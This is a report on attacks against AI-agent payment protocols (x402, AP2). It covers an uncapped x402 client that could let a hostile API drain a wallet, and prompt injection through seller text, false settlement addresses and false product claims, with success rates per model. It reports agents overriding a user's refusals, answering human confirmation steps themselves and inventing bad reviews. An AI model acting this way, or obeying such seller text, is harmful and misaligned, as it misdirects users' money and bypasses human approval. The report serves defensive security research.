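| Start and expiry times of the signed transfer | Client |
| One-time number that prevents reuse | Client |

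The seller can also change the price and the recipient from one request to the next. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) presents this as a useful feature for marketplaces that collect money for many sellers, and for services whose price depends on the request. A client therefore can't treat a new price or recipient as a sign of fraud.

At stage 4, the facilitator checks that the signature is valid, the wallet holds enough money, the amount is at least the seller's price, the transfer is within its time limits, its details match the seller's terms, and a simulated transfer succeeds. These checks make sure that the seller gets paid. None of them limits how much the seller can charge, so if a seller asks for $400 and the client signs for $400, the payment passes. The specification leaves budgets to whoever builds the client.

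### A default client with no limit

V12 sells automated code audits. Zellic (2025), the security company behind the tool, wanted it to be at least as good as the worst auditing firms and warned that AI could not find every bug. V12 reviewed the x402 SDKs, which are packages of code that developers build into their own programs, and ran tests on its own machines. It found 25 flaws. A Russian news report counts three as critical, 13 as high severity and nine as medium or low (Antipov, 2026).

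The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the default client, which took the first payment option on the seller's list and had no limit on the amount. A hostile API could answer a routine data request with a charge for the wallet's full balance of a supported token, and the client could sign the payment.

Suppose the agent in the weather example has $400 in USDC in its wallet and the forecast service is hostile. The first forecast costs one cent, as advertised. That payment reveals the wallet's address, so the attacker can look up its balance. When the agent asks for a second forecast, the server sets the price at $399.99, the client signs the payment, and the attacker collects the money.

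The seller writes the whole list of options, which was a bigger problem than the client taking the first one. Even a client that always chose the cheapest option would have paid $399.99 if it were the only one listed.

V12 also gave a critical rating to a flaw in x402's login feature, which lets a wallet's owner log in to a website by signing a message. The client did not check that the website named in the message was the one it was visiting, so a hostile server could have obtained a signature for a different site and tried to log in there as the owner. V12's test produced such a signature but did not take over a real account. A similar comparison of addresses reduced password leaks to lookalike sites in CredLeakBench.

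### Automatic signing and no limit in the application

The client would have paid the $399.99 only if it signed payments automatically and the developer had set no limit in the application.

Automatic signing is a normal way to use x402. Cloudflare's *Pay from coding tools* shows developers how to connect a coding agent to a wallet so that it pays and retries whenever it receives a 402 response. In other set-ups, such as the one in MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)*, the agent shows the user the token, amount, blockchain and recipient, and pays only after the user approves. A user who expected to pay one cent would have had an obvious reason to refuse a higher charge.

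Developers could also set their own limits. The x402 Foundation's *x402 Go Package* (2026), which documents a version from May, lists ways to add a payment policy, change how the client selects a payment option, and run a check that can cancel a payment before the client creates it. The example client in Base's *Call a paid service* pays in only one token and caps spending per request and per session. A client without any of these limits still worked with honest sellers, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

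Earlier x402 software limited payments by default. Sei's *x402 fetch*, a guide to an older client, gives a default maximum of 0.1 USDC, or ten cents. Coinbase documents the same default for a payment function in its SDK. The x402 developers rewrote their SDK from scratch for version 2 of the standard, which Reppel and colleagues announced in December 2025. The limit may have disappeared in that rewrite, though it is unclear whether anyone removed it on purpose. A developer who switched from the old client to the new one could easily have assumed the limit was still there.

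Neither V12 nor the x402 Foundation, which maintains the SDKs, has publicly reported an attack that used any of the three critical flaws. An emptied wallet is much harder to overlook than a $3 charge, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that no attack has happened here than it is with the fake licence fee. An attack could still have gone unrecognised, because the blockchain would show only a validly signed transfer and the owner might blame a stolen key.

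One real theft is easy to confuse with this flaw, but it did not depend on a seller's price or on the default client. In October 2025, according to the news site ForkLog, an attacker took USDC from more than 200 users of the service 402bridge and converted it into 4.2 ether. The attacker had taken control of 402bridge's smart contract, a program on the blockchain that the users had given permission to move their tokens.

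### The fix of 18 August

V12 reported the critical and high-severity flaws on 12 August 2026. The foundation released new versions of the TypeScript, Python and Go clients six days later, and V12 published its findings on 22 October. V12 has a commercial interest in finding serious flaws, but the foundation changed the code quickly, which is good evidence that this one was real. Antipov says another security company, Orbis AppSec, examined the changes and matched the fixes to the August releases.

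By default, the new clients refuse any payment above $1 and pay only in dollar stablecoins that the SDK recognises, such as USDC.

The restriction to stablecoins makes the dollar cap workable. x402 amounts are in a token's smallest unit. A million units of USDC are worth $1, but a million units of a bitcoin-backed token with eight decimal places are a hundredth of a bitcoin, or $600 at a price of $60,000 per bitcoin. To enforce a cap in dollars, the client needs each token's dollar value.

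With the new version, the agent's client would not sign a payment of $399.99. It would still sign one of $1, which is a hundred times the advertised price of the forecast and about 18 times the average x402 payment in Jin and colleagues' sample. The cap also applies to each payment separately, so an agent that kept requesting forecasts from the hostile service could still empty its wallet in about 400 requests, unless its developer had set a total budget.

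The August fix would not have stopped the attacker behind the fake Python documentation. The $3 fee is above the new cap, but the attacker asked for a card payment or a direct transfer of ether, and neither goes through the x402 client.

### Developers got no warning

Developers have to install the new version to get the fixes, and many update only when prompted. The Hacker News found that, as of 23 October, the foundation had published no security advisory for the three critical flaws. Its changelogs listed the fixes without describing them as security fixes.

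The automatic checks didn't flag the flaw either. The command npm audit compares a TypeScript project's packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, and it returned no advisories for the last versions before the fix. PyPI also listed no vulnerabilities for the last unfixed Python version.

The project had issued advisories before, in August 2025 (GitLab, *x402 SDK vulnerable in outdated versions in resource servers for builders*, 2025) and March 2026 (GitLab, *x402 SDK Security Advisory*, 2026). Both concerned servers that accept payments, and in both the developers stated that users' funds were not directly affected. By late October, they had not warned payers about the client flaw, which could empty a wallet.

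Until V12 published the details on 22 October, there was a reason to keep the release quiet. A prominent warning in August would have told attackers where to look while most agents were still running the old client.

Some careful developers may have stayed exposed for longer than careless ones because they keep every package at a reviewed version. This is a sensible defence against malicious updates, but without an advisory it also keeps the client with no payment cap in place. The new cap can also interrupt legitimate payments above $1, which gives some developers a reason to postpone the update.

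### One deception is enough

In Zscaler's test of the fake Python documentation, the model saw the $3 fee and had to decide whether to pay it. When a client pays automatically through x402, the model may only decide whether to call the API. The client receives the 402 response, signs the payment and retries the request, so the model can receive the data it requested without processing the price.

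An attacker exploiting this flaw could copy a genuine weather service's documentation and change only the API's web address. The copy could advertise a price of one cent and contain no hidden text or wallet address. The advertised price would pass a model's check, because the server demands $399.99 only after the client calls it.

After that, the attacker did not have to persuade a language model, because the old client always signed if its two conditions held and the wallet had enough money.

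The agent could also reach the hostile API without a false guide, through a lapsed domain or a manipulated catalogue of paid services. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* that agents in their catalogue test chose a single service with specially written metadata up to 71.8% of the time.

None of these experiments tested the full attack, from false guide to emptied wallet. V12 tested only the payment code, while Shmueli and Pandex tested only whether agents follow faulty documentation. None tested whether an agent would call an API because a false guide told it to. That seems likely, since calling an API is a smaller step than installing a stranger's package, which many agents in the documentation experiments did or prepared to do.

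### Most published attacks on x402 cheat the seller

Researchers have found many other weaknesses in x402, but most let a dishonest buyer get something without paying. These attacks exploit the gap between stages 4 and 5. The facilitator confirms that a payment looks valid before the money moves, so a seller who delivers at that point may never be paid.

Li and colleagues ran more than 25,000 payment requests on local blockchains and a public test network, and also examined live services. One live service made 248 deliveries for a single payment because its server did not record that the buyer had already used the payment. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five classes of flaw, and the attacker in all of them is a malicious buyer. In one class, the buyer signs a payment for one item and attaches it to a request for a different item at the same price.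 This works because an x402 signature covers the amount and the recipient but not the item.

V12's remaining critical flaw also belongs in this group. On the Solana blockchain, the TypeScript facilitator software accepted a token approval as a payment. An approval lets another account spend tokens later but doesn't transfer any. The seller would have delivered without being paid, and the facilitator would have paid the network fee.

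| Attack | Who loses | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| The seller delivers before the payment is final, and the payment then fails | Seller | Li and colleagues |
| The buyer uses one payment for many deliveries | Seller | Li and colleagues, Ling and colleagues |
| A web cache stores paid content and gives it to people who have not paid | Seller | Li and colleagues |
| The buyer uses a payment for one item to get another | Seller | Ling and colleagues |
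| The facilitator mistakes a token approval for a payment | Seller and facilitator | The Hacker News |
| A third party submits the signed payment first, and the server then refuses service | Payer | Li and colleagues |
| Manipulated catalogue entries lead agents to a hostile service | Payer | Li and colleagues |
| The client signs a login message for the wrong website | Payer | The Hacker News |
| The client signs for any amount the seller demands | Payer | The Hacker News |

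Facilitators also have weaknesses. Four Pillars' *Centralized responsibility is all x402 needs* summarises a study of 15 major facilitators that found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers grouped the resulting attacks into free shopping, asset theft, denial of service and abuse of network fees. The operators have fixed some of these problems and are working on the rest. Because many sellers share a facilitator, a flaw in one facilitator can affect every seller that uses it.

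The academic studies could easily have missed the client's lack of a payment limit. Li and colleagues assume in their main analysis that sellers follow the protocol, and leave fully malicious sellers to a later discussion. Ling and colleagues consider a payment's value correct if it is at least the seller's price, so a $399.99 payment passes if the seller asks for $399.99. Signing that payment broke no rule of the standard, so a search for broken rules would not have found the flaw.

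Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, make fewer assumptions about the paying side. They analysed x402 and three other protocols, including AP2, with Tamarin, a program that looks for any sequence of steps that would violate a stated security property. Their 86 test cases produced 40 previously undocumented findings. They do not trust the agent to preserve what its user wanted, because prompt injection or a reasoning error could change it, and they trust a wallet only for the terms it explicitly confirms. An x402 signature confirms an amount and a recipient, but not that the user wanted the purchase or would have accepted the price.

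## Seller text that misdirects a correctly signed payment

The signed mandates in Google's AP2 are meant to show that the user authorised the purchase, which an x402 signature does not show. But in tests, researchers have used a seller's text to change a mandate's contents before anyone signs it. Every signature is then valid, but the user buys the wrong product or pays too much.

Google published AP2 in 2025. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the first version, in which an "intent mandate" recorded the user's request and a "cart mandate" recorded the item and price. The current version, 0.2, released in April 2026, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money, and lets agents buy while the user is away. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google released this version while handing the protocol over to the FIDO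 Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

### Who signs what, and in which order

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a camera that costs no more than $50. If the user stays to approve the purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out this order:

1. The agent searches the shops and fills a cart.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
3. The agent drafts the two mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
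4. A "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model, shows the purchase to the user. Once the user approves, the user's key or that of a trusted agent provider signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a credential for this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its payment processor collects the money.

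If the user wants the agent to complete the purchase on its own, the user first approves "open" mandates, which set limits such as a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. These mandates also include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. The agent then finds a camera, the merchant signs the checkout, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The credential provider and the merchant each check that the purchase stays within the limits.

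### What a valid signature proves

If everyone performs these checks, a valid set of mandates proves that the payment belongs to this checkout and that nobody has altered either since they were signed. It also proves that the user approved the purchase or that it fits the limits the user approved. The merchant's signature shows that the merchant made the offer, but not that the product description is true.

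Before anyone signs, the agent reads product descriptions, search results and messages from other agents, and no signature covers how the agent used them. Jiang and colleagues describe the general problem that a user may authorise a task before the merchant or the terms are known, so every later step can be valid even though the purchase as a whole contradicts what the user authorised.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and that developers must treat every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on the limits in open mandates to contain the damage when a seller manipulates an agent. With a $50 maximum and one permitted shop, a manipulated agent could waste at most $50 at that shop. This protection depends on how well the limits are set, and the agent drafts them. When the user is present, there are no open mandates, so the main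 safeguard is the user's check of the cart.

### A $50 camera with an $80 limit

The camera example comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which showed how a seller could widen the limits before the user approves them. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available. The agent in this test included a language model that compared the drafted mandates with the user's request and was supposed to raise an alert if they differed.

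The attack depended on an earlier change to this checker's instructions, which made it accept differences the context seemed to justify. The seller then stated in its terms that a $50 purchase might need authorisation for up to $80 and that the payee would be decided at checkout. Its price-quoting tool returned a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent's software copied this into the open Payment Mandate, which then allowed a payment of up to $80 to any payee.

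The trusted surface showed the user a camera expected to cost $50 and described the higher limit as headroom. The checker raised no alert, and the user approved. The seller later charged $80 for the same camera, and the agent signed the payment.

A careful user could have refused, since the higher limit was on the screen. The attack also required a checker that was already too lenient. Aviv and colleagues showed that these weaknesses can together produce a valid overcharge, but did not show how often that would happen. They recommend that ordinary software enforce the user's maximum, display the exact figure, and reject a mandate without a payee unless the user has explicitly agreed to the omission.

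Another demonstration adapted typosquatting to the tools that agents use. A competitor on a shared platform gave its price-quoting tool almost the same name as the genuine one, and the agent sent some of its requests to the competitor's tool by mistake. The competitor returned correct prices, so nothing looked wrong, but it learned a live transaction number and used it to call functions reserved for the credential provider.

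### A product description that always ranked first

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta described the first published attack of this kind on AP2 in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026). They built a shopping system on the protocol's first version and used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all its agents. The user was present and always made the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes.

In one attack, a dishonest merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent ranked it first in all ten trials. In ten trials with ordinary descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. Chance cannot explain this difference. The product partly suited the request in four of the attacked trials, but in the other six the ranking clearly went against the user's preferences, such as brand.

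Debi and colleagues measured the ranking, not purchases. A user who had asked for one brand might have noticed a different one in the cart and refused to approve the purchase. The test also covered only one model and one request.

In the other attack, a malicious user rather than a seller typed instructions to make the agent reveal other customers' stored data. The agent did so in two of ten trials and made partial attempts in three more. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. A conventional access check would stop this leak, because the credential provider's software can refuse requests for any account except the one logged in.

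### From one description to a signed mandate

In *Poisoned Mandates*, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera of the company Repello AI described an attack that affected more than the ranking. They put text into a single product-description field and followed it through AP2's reference implementation, the sample code that shows developers how the protocol works. The attacker needed only to be a registered merchant with an ordinary shop.

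The researchers built five attacks of increasing severity. In the first, the agent presented the wrong product. In the second, it overrode a user who had said no seven times. In the third, the seller's text passed from agent to agent and bypassed eight points where a human should have confirmed, including a one-time password check. The agent also made up bad reviews of a competitor's product and, in the last attack, spoiled an unrelated purchase that the user made later. Each attack ended with a valid signed payment mandate for something the user had never approved.

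The abstract gives no model names, numbers of trials or success rates, so it shows that these attacks are possible but not that they are reliable. The third attack is hard to reconcile with the specification, which does not allow a language model to run the trusted surface. If the agent could answer the confirmation requests itself, the sample code probably did not enforce this rule. A deployed service that enforced it might stop the third attack but probably not the first, because a user can approve a product without knowing that a better one existed.

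### A false settlement address presented as a compliance rule

A seller's text can also change the payee. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) studied AP2's reference code and two other platforms, CoralOS and uAgents, in July. CoralOS is server software that coordinates agents and has a marketplace of services. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a toolkit for building agents that find and message each other.

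On CoralOS, Louck tested a false description of a payment service. According to the description, marketplace policy required every payment to go to a particular settlement address for auditing, but the address belonged to the attacker.

To deliver this text, the attacker had to control the marketplace's server or redirect traffic meant for it, which is harder than opening a shop. CoralOS accepted the false description because it did not check for a signature. Louck calls a weakness "structural" if it can be exploited whichever model the agent uses, and the missing signature check is structural. But whether the agent used the false address depended on the model.

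Louck tested eight models with three wordings: the compliance rule, a technical override and a claim of authority. Each model received each wording 20 times at each of three randomness settings, for 180 trials per model and 1,440 in total. An attack counted as successful only if the model named the false address as the wallet it had used, so a refusal that quoted the address did not count.

| Model | Used the attacker's address | Typical response when it did not |
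|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | None |
| Mistral Large | 99% | Not described |
| GPT-4o | 68% | Declined without a reason |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | Called the transaction potentially fraudulent |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | Pointed out the changed recipient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | Identified a prompt injection |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | Ignored the address without comment |

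The three wordings worked about equally well. Louck reports success rates of 48% to 56%, slightly too high to match the table's average of 47%.

Louck credits "alignment training" for the refusals but did not compare how the companies trained their models, and OpenAI trains GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests too. Price alone does not explain the results, since Claude 3 Haiku is a small, cheap model and never used the address. Some of these models were old by July 2026.

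No money moved in these trials. In a separate attack without a language model, CoralOS requested a remote server's wallet address and accepted the attacker's address as the payee of a Solana payment. Louck also combined this attack with the false description and a stolen login secret in one run, and counts the result as financial theft. But that run stopped before any transfer because the test network limited its supply of free coins.

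### AIP-Bench and the other weaknesses

Louck counts 33 structural weaknesses: 11 in CoralOS (including the combined attack), 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. The accompanying benchmark, AIP-Bench, lets others repeat the tests. Many earlier benchmarks use a language model to decide whether an attack has worked, and that model can make mistakes or be manipulated by the injected text. AIP-Bench uses fixed rules instead, such as checking whether the attacker's wallet address appears in the payment request.

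Many of the CoralOS attacks ran against working copies of the software on the researcher's own machines. Most of the AP2 findings come from reading the sample code. One AP2 finding is that the Python version skips the certificate check if the file that lists trusted certificates is missing. It then accepts a mandate signed with a certificate that anyone could have made, so a signature that passes proves almost nothing about who approved the purchase. The Go version does not have this fault.

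Louck also built a defence called PCAT, a program that sits between the agent and the services it uses. It blocked the false description because the marketplace had not signed it, and it let through all 10,000 harmless requests in a separate test. But a marketplace could sign a description without checking what the seller wrote, and PCAT would then pass the description on.

### Compared with documentation that names a payee

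The false settlement address resembles poisoned documentation because both present the agent with a payment destination as an ordinary technical requirement. Shmueli's doctored Stripe guide made a similar appeal to an industry rule.

Models may still react differently to the two attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro paid the $3 licence fee in Zscaler's test of the fake Python documentation, but did not use the false settlement address in any of 180 trials. Llama 3.3 70B also paid the fee, but used the address in only 10% of trials. One possible reason is that a seller naming its own account looks normal, while a notice redirecting somebody else's payment to a new address resembles a well-known fraud. The two tests also gave the models different tasks and instructions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

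AP2's list of permitted payees could stop both attacks, but only if the list comes from a source the attacker cannot influence. Suppose a company allows its agent to pay only its existing weather service. If the agent reads an altered guide and tries to pay the attacker's account listed there, the credential provider will reject the payment. But if the agent builds the list from that guide, the attacker's account becomes a permitted payee, and the signed mandate is evidence that the user authorised the payment.

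### A factual claim works where an instruction fails

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested three attacks that need only a merchant's text (*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). They ran AP2's unmodified version 0.2 sample code with 51 made-up users, on the cheap Gemini models that the sample agents use or are due to move to.

| What the merchant's text did | Model | Successful trials |
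|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Caused a false cart, for example with an extra item or a changed price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Made a claim that led the agent to choose a dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The first two rates are the best of three rounds, and the researchers improved the wording between rounds. The first attack started at 32% and the second at 14%. A merchant who made only one attempt would probably do worse.

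The third attack contains no instruction, so a model trained to reject injected commands has no command to reject. The merchant might falsely state that the cheaper camera has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. All 17 Google models in the comparison were misled by such claims, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had always avoided the false settlement address, was misled in 61.9% of trials. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 checked availability with the merchant, suggested another product or declined to recommend the more expensive one.

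An agent is not obviously wrong to believe a shop about its own stock, and a human shopper might do the same. The harm is smaller than in a theft because the user receives a real product at its advertised price. But a dishonest seller could still earn a lot from many small overpayments, and users would see nothing in the cart to object to.

Louck and colleagues also tried the claims on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest claim into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. When it fetched a web page containing one of four such claims, it recommended the more expensive item in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the claim. It never did so in 12 trials with a page that made no claim. Google's protection apparently worked better on text the user typed than on web pages the assistant read. The assistant only made recommendations in these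 tests and did not buy anything.

### How to bind the decision as well as the transaction

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which records some of what happened before the signing and compares the purchase with that record. It handles each of the three attacks differently.

A-VIP protects stored payment details by preventing the agent from choosing whose account to look up. The agent sends only the number of the current login session and receives a token that it cannot read. The token is tied to one session, one cart and one merchant, works once and soon expires. An instruction to fetch another customer's card has no effect because the agent cannot name that customer. The researchers confirmed this design with a program that checks every state a small model of the system can reach.

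To protect the cart, the software saves each product's identifier, price and currency at the moment the agent sees the listing. It accepts the signed cart only under these conditions:

- Every item was in the listing, at the same price and in the same currency.
- The quantity is no higher than the user requested.
- The total equals the sum of the lines.
- The payee is the merchant that displayed the product.

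These checks rejected all seven kinds of false cart in the tests. But they accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks of the third type, because those carts accurately recorded a real offer.

A-VIP can therefore only flag a manipulated choice. It asks the user to confirm if the user has set no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

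The software adds about 20 milliseconds to each purchase on a laptop and makes no extra call to a language model. Louck and colleagues tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It asked for an unnecessary confirmation in all 16 requests without a stated budget and in none of the 8 with one.

Besides computing time, the researchers' plan for introducing A-VIP requires changes at both the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor, followed by an onboarding step for each merchant, even though they list "no merchant re-onboarding" among the requirements that A-VIP meets. Until a merchant completes the onboarding step, its customers' stored payment details remain exposed to the first attack.

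### What the proposal leaves open

Louck and colleagues' claim that a stated budget removes the needless confirmations without weakening the protection is doubtful. Under their rule, a purchase within the budget needs no confirmation, so a seller could steer a user with a $150 budget from a $90 camera to a $140 one without the user noticing. The rule also misses a promoted product that costs no more than the alternatives, and it depends on users reading the confirmation request before they approve it.

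The claim that the cart checks cause no false alarms rests mainly on their design. The only measured evidence is from the 68 carts in the third attack, which all matched their listings. Carts from real shops may not match as consistently. For example, if a shop adds a delivery charge only after the customer enters an address, the software would reject the cart unless the shop displayed the charge as a separate line.

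A second layer of A-VIP, its weakest part, scans merchants' text for suspicious instructions. It wrongly blocked 6 of 50 difficult but harmless texts, including developer documentation, and missed 79% of reworded attacks on the cart. The researchers therefore treat it as secondary.

AP2's limits stop some of these attacks, but only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues applied the protocol's checks to purchases that 27 models had made after reading false claims. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker, and a maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated charges. All 597 carts with an unwanted extra item passed because the total had not changed. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the limits empty, and the code treats an empty list as no restriction.

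Neither AP2 nor A-VIP would detect an impostor that sells under its own account. A-VIP compares the payee with the merchant that displayed the product, and on the fake Python documentation page these were the same party. If that attacker had joined an AP2 marketplace, the offer, the cart and the payee would all have matched. None of the records that A-VIP compares shows that the library did not need a licence.

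### Sample code, a live assistant and Google's replies

None of these studies manipulated a real customer's payment. They differ in what the researchers tested and how close the attack came to a purchase.

| Study | System tested | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Debi and colleagues | Own shopping system on AP2's first version | A product ranked first |
| Bhorpe and colleagues | AP2's reference code | A signed payment mandate |
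| Louck | Working copies of CoralOS and uAgents, AP2's reference code | CoralOS accepted the attacker's wallet as payee |
| Aviv and colleagues | Own AP2 test system | An $80 checkout with signed mandates |
| Louck and colleagues | AP2's reference code | A signed cart with false contents |
| Louck and colleagues | Google's consumer assistant | A recommendation |

Results from sample code can matter for real customers because developers often start from that code. But a payment company might replace the sample agents, choose a stronger model and add its own checks. Until someone can test a complete public AP2 service, the success rates are better evidence about the samples than about the protocol.

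Google has responded differently to different reports. It rejected the July study's AP2 findings under its reward programme for open-source software, which placed them in its OT2 and OT3 tiers. By then, CoralOS had fixed one of its 11 weaknesses in a newer version, but Louck was still waiting for replies from CoralOS and Fetch.ai.

Louck and colleagues write that AP2's vendor accepted the September attack on stored payment details as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, though the attack still worked on the reference code when they published. They separately reported the attacks based on factual claims, and those were still under review. Jiang and colleagues also sent their findings to the developers of the four protocols they analysed, who were still investigating or fixing several of the issues.

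## Checking who will receive the money

AP2 and A-VIP can confirm that a payment goes to the merchant that made the offer. To check whether that merchant is the business it claims to be, the agent's software needs a source other than the offer, such as a catalogue, a payment company or a list that the user's employer keeps.

### Four questions behind the word "verified"

A "verified" seller may have passed any of four checks. Passing one doesn't mean that the seller would pass the others.

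| Question | A way to answer it | A case where the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the business's genuine domain? | Compare the address with one from a trusted source | The copy of DeBank |
| Does this account belong to the named business? | Ask the business, using contact details already on file | The false settlement address on CoralOS |
| Is the business authorised to sell this service? | Look for the seller on the original provider's own website | Probably some of the resellers on Agentic Market, described below |
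| Does the service work? | Make a small test purchase | The fake licence key for the Python library |

Software can easily compare domains, and in CredLeakBench this greatly helped most models once they had the genuine address. It is harder to check whether a seller is authorised, because few companies publish a machine-readable list of their resellers.

A successful test purchase does not prove that the agent is paying the right party. An impostor could buy forecasts from a genuine weather service and resell them under that service's name, so the agent would receive correct data while paying the impostor.

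### Why a Stripe or PayPal link is not enough

The attacker behind the fake Python documentation took card payments through a genuine Stripe checkout link. An agent that checked the link's domain would have learned that it belonged to Stripe, but nothing about the seller's own domain, because unrelated businesses use the same Stripe domain. The link also doesn't show that the account belongs to the business named on the page, that this business is allowed to sell the product, or that the product exists. A PayPal link has the same limits.

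Acquirers, the companies that process card payments for merchants, have to look at a merchant's website before accepting the merchant, according to Vorniceanu. But the agent does not see the result of this review, and the merchant can change its website afterwards. In the same article, the consultant Chris Jones suggests that acquirers may need to repeat the review continually.

Fraudsters can collect money through a reputable payment service. *Stripe has now blocked the Company Registry fraud* (2024), by the think tank Tax Policy Associates, describes a British fraud in which official-looking letters charged newly formed companies £45. Stripe processed all the victims' payments, then quickly blocked the fraudsters after the think tank reported them. The victims were people, but an AI agent that trusted the Stripe name would have been no better protected.

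Stripe's involvement also doesn't guarantee a refund. Stripe tells customers that it is not authorised to issue refunds on a business's behalf, and that anyone who suspects fraud should contact their bank and dispute the charge.

### How a service enters the Bazaar

Coinbase's catalogue, the x402 Bazaar, lists services automatically after one payment. Sellers describe the service in the payment request that their server sends to buyers. According to Coinbase's *Configure discovery with the CDP SDK*, indexing takes up to 15 minutes after a payment settles through the company's facilitator.

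The seller writes nearly everything in the listing. x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)* explains that the service's name, topic tags, icon and wallet address all come from the seller's own server. Neither document describes a check that the seller owns the name it enters, so an impostor could try to list a service under a well-known company's name and logo.

Coinbase screens the descriptions and refuses or removes any listing with text that could instruct an agent instead of describing the service. This could stop an injected command like those in the AP2 experiments. It would not necessarily stop a false company name or a false claim, since neither has to contain an instruction.

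A service drops out of the catalogue after 30 days without a payment, but a seller can easily avoid this by paying itself from a second wallet. An agent therefore can't reliably answer any of the four questions from a listing, which shows only that somebody, possibly the seller, recently paid the service through Coinbase's facilitator and that the service's description passed the screen.

The search ranking adds some information. Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)* describes a ranking based on relevance and quality, where quality includes recent calls, the number of different payers and how complete the description is. But an attacker can create extra payers for almost nothing. Coinbase limits the number of results from one domain, which makes flooding the results harder but does not show whether the payers are independent. Binance's *B402 Bazaar*, another open catalogue, also ranks services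 partly by recent activity and buyer diversity.

In June 2026, Ling and colleagues compared the catalogue's size with the number of services that worked. The 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base shared only 811 payment addresses and 910 hosts (the domains that serve them). Of the hosts, 52% returned a live payment request. The researchers sent a single web request of the simplest type to one service per host, so they may have missed some that worked. Only 249 of the 811 addresses had ever earned $10.

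Coinbase's editors also choose a smaller group of services to feature. Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)* requires 99% availability over 30 days, a complete description and live payments, and regular probes check that the service is still running. Meeting these requirements is good evidence that a server responds, but the seller does not have to prove that it is the company whose data it sells.

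### Unauthorised resellers on Agentic Market

In April 2026, Coinbase opened Agentic Market, a public storefront for the Bazaar. In *Introducing Agentic.Market*, Prince and Organ (2026) announced thousands of services, with 70 curated ones listed above the rest. They gave Google Maps, Bloomberg and LinkedIn as examples but did not say who was selling access to each.

That week, Bankless' *Who Authorized This?* examined three services that third parties appeared to be selling without permission:

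- Wolfram Alpha, which answers factual and mathematical questions, bans resellers and aggregators in its terms.
- Amadeus, a travel data company, limits customers to internal use and requires certification for any third-party connection.
- Google Flights has no public API. The seller obtained the data through SerpApi, a company that Google is suing for scraping its search results and reselling access to them.

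None of the three companies had announced support for x402. Bankless infers from the published terms that no permission was given, so a private agreement is possible, though the ban in Wolfram Alpha's terms seems to make one unlikely in its case.

These sellers may well have delivered real data, in which case a buyer would get what it paid for until the original company cut the reseller off. Bankless is mainly concerned about the original companies, which pay for the extra traffic and receive none of the fee.

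The greater problem for an agent is that an honest reseller, an unauthorised one and an impostor can have nearly identical listings. Bankless found no mark on Agentic Market that distinguished a company's own service from a reseller's. The directory for MPP, a rival payment protocol, put a green circle on services that the original company had connected itself. Such a mark shows that a service is authorised, provided that the directory's operator checks who connected it.

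An agent can sometimes check the recipient itself. Exa, an AI search company, announced its own x402 service in April, so an agent could compare a listing's web address with the one in Exa's documentation. This works only if the agent already knows Exa's genuine domain.

### Circle's marketplace

Circle runs a smaller catalogue of more than 600 services, which it describes as curated. All of them accept Circle's stablecoin, USDC, so the company benefits when agents use the catalogue.

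According to Circle's *How-to*, a seller fills in a form with the service's web address, its payout wallet and a short description. Circle's staff review the application by hand, although the company plans to automate submissions. Circle also checks the wallet against sanctions lists, and keeps checking it for as long as the service is listed. Software regularly tests whether the service is reachable and removes it if it is not.

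Sanctions screening catches wallets that a government or screening company has already linked to a sanctioned party, so a fraudster with a new wallet would pass. Circle advertises a "quality bar" based on health and uptime checks, which a fraudulent service can pass by staying online. Staff may notice an obvious impostor during the review, but the published steps do not require the seller to prove that it owns the brand or has permission to resell the data.

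### Visa's directory

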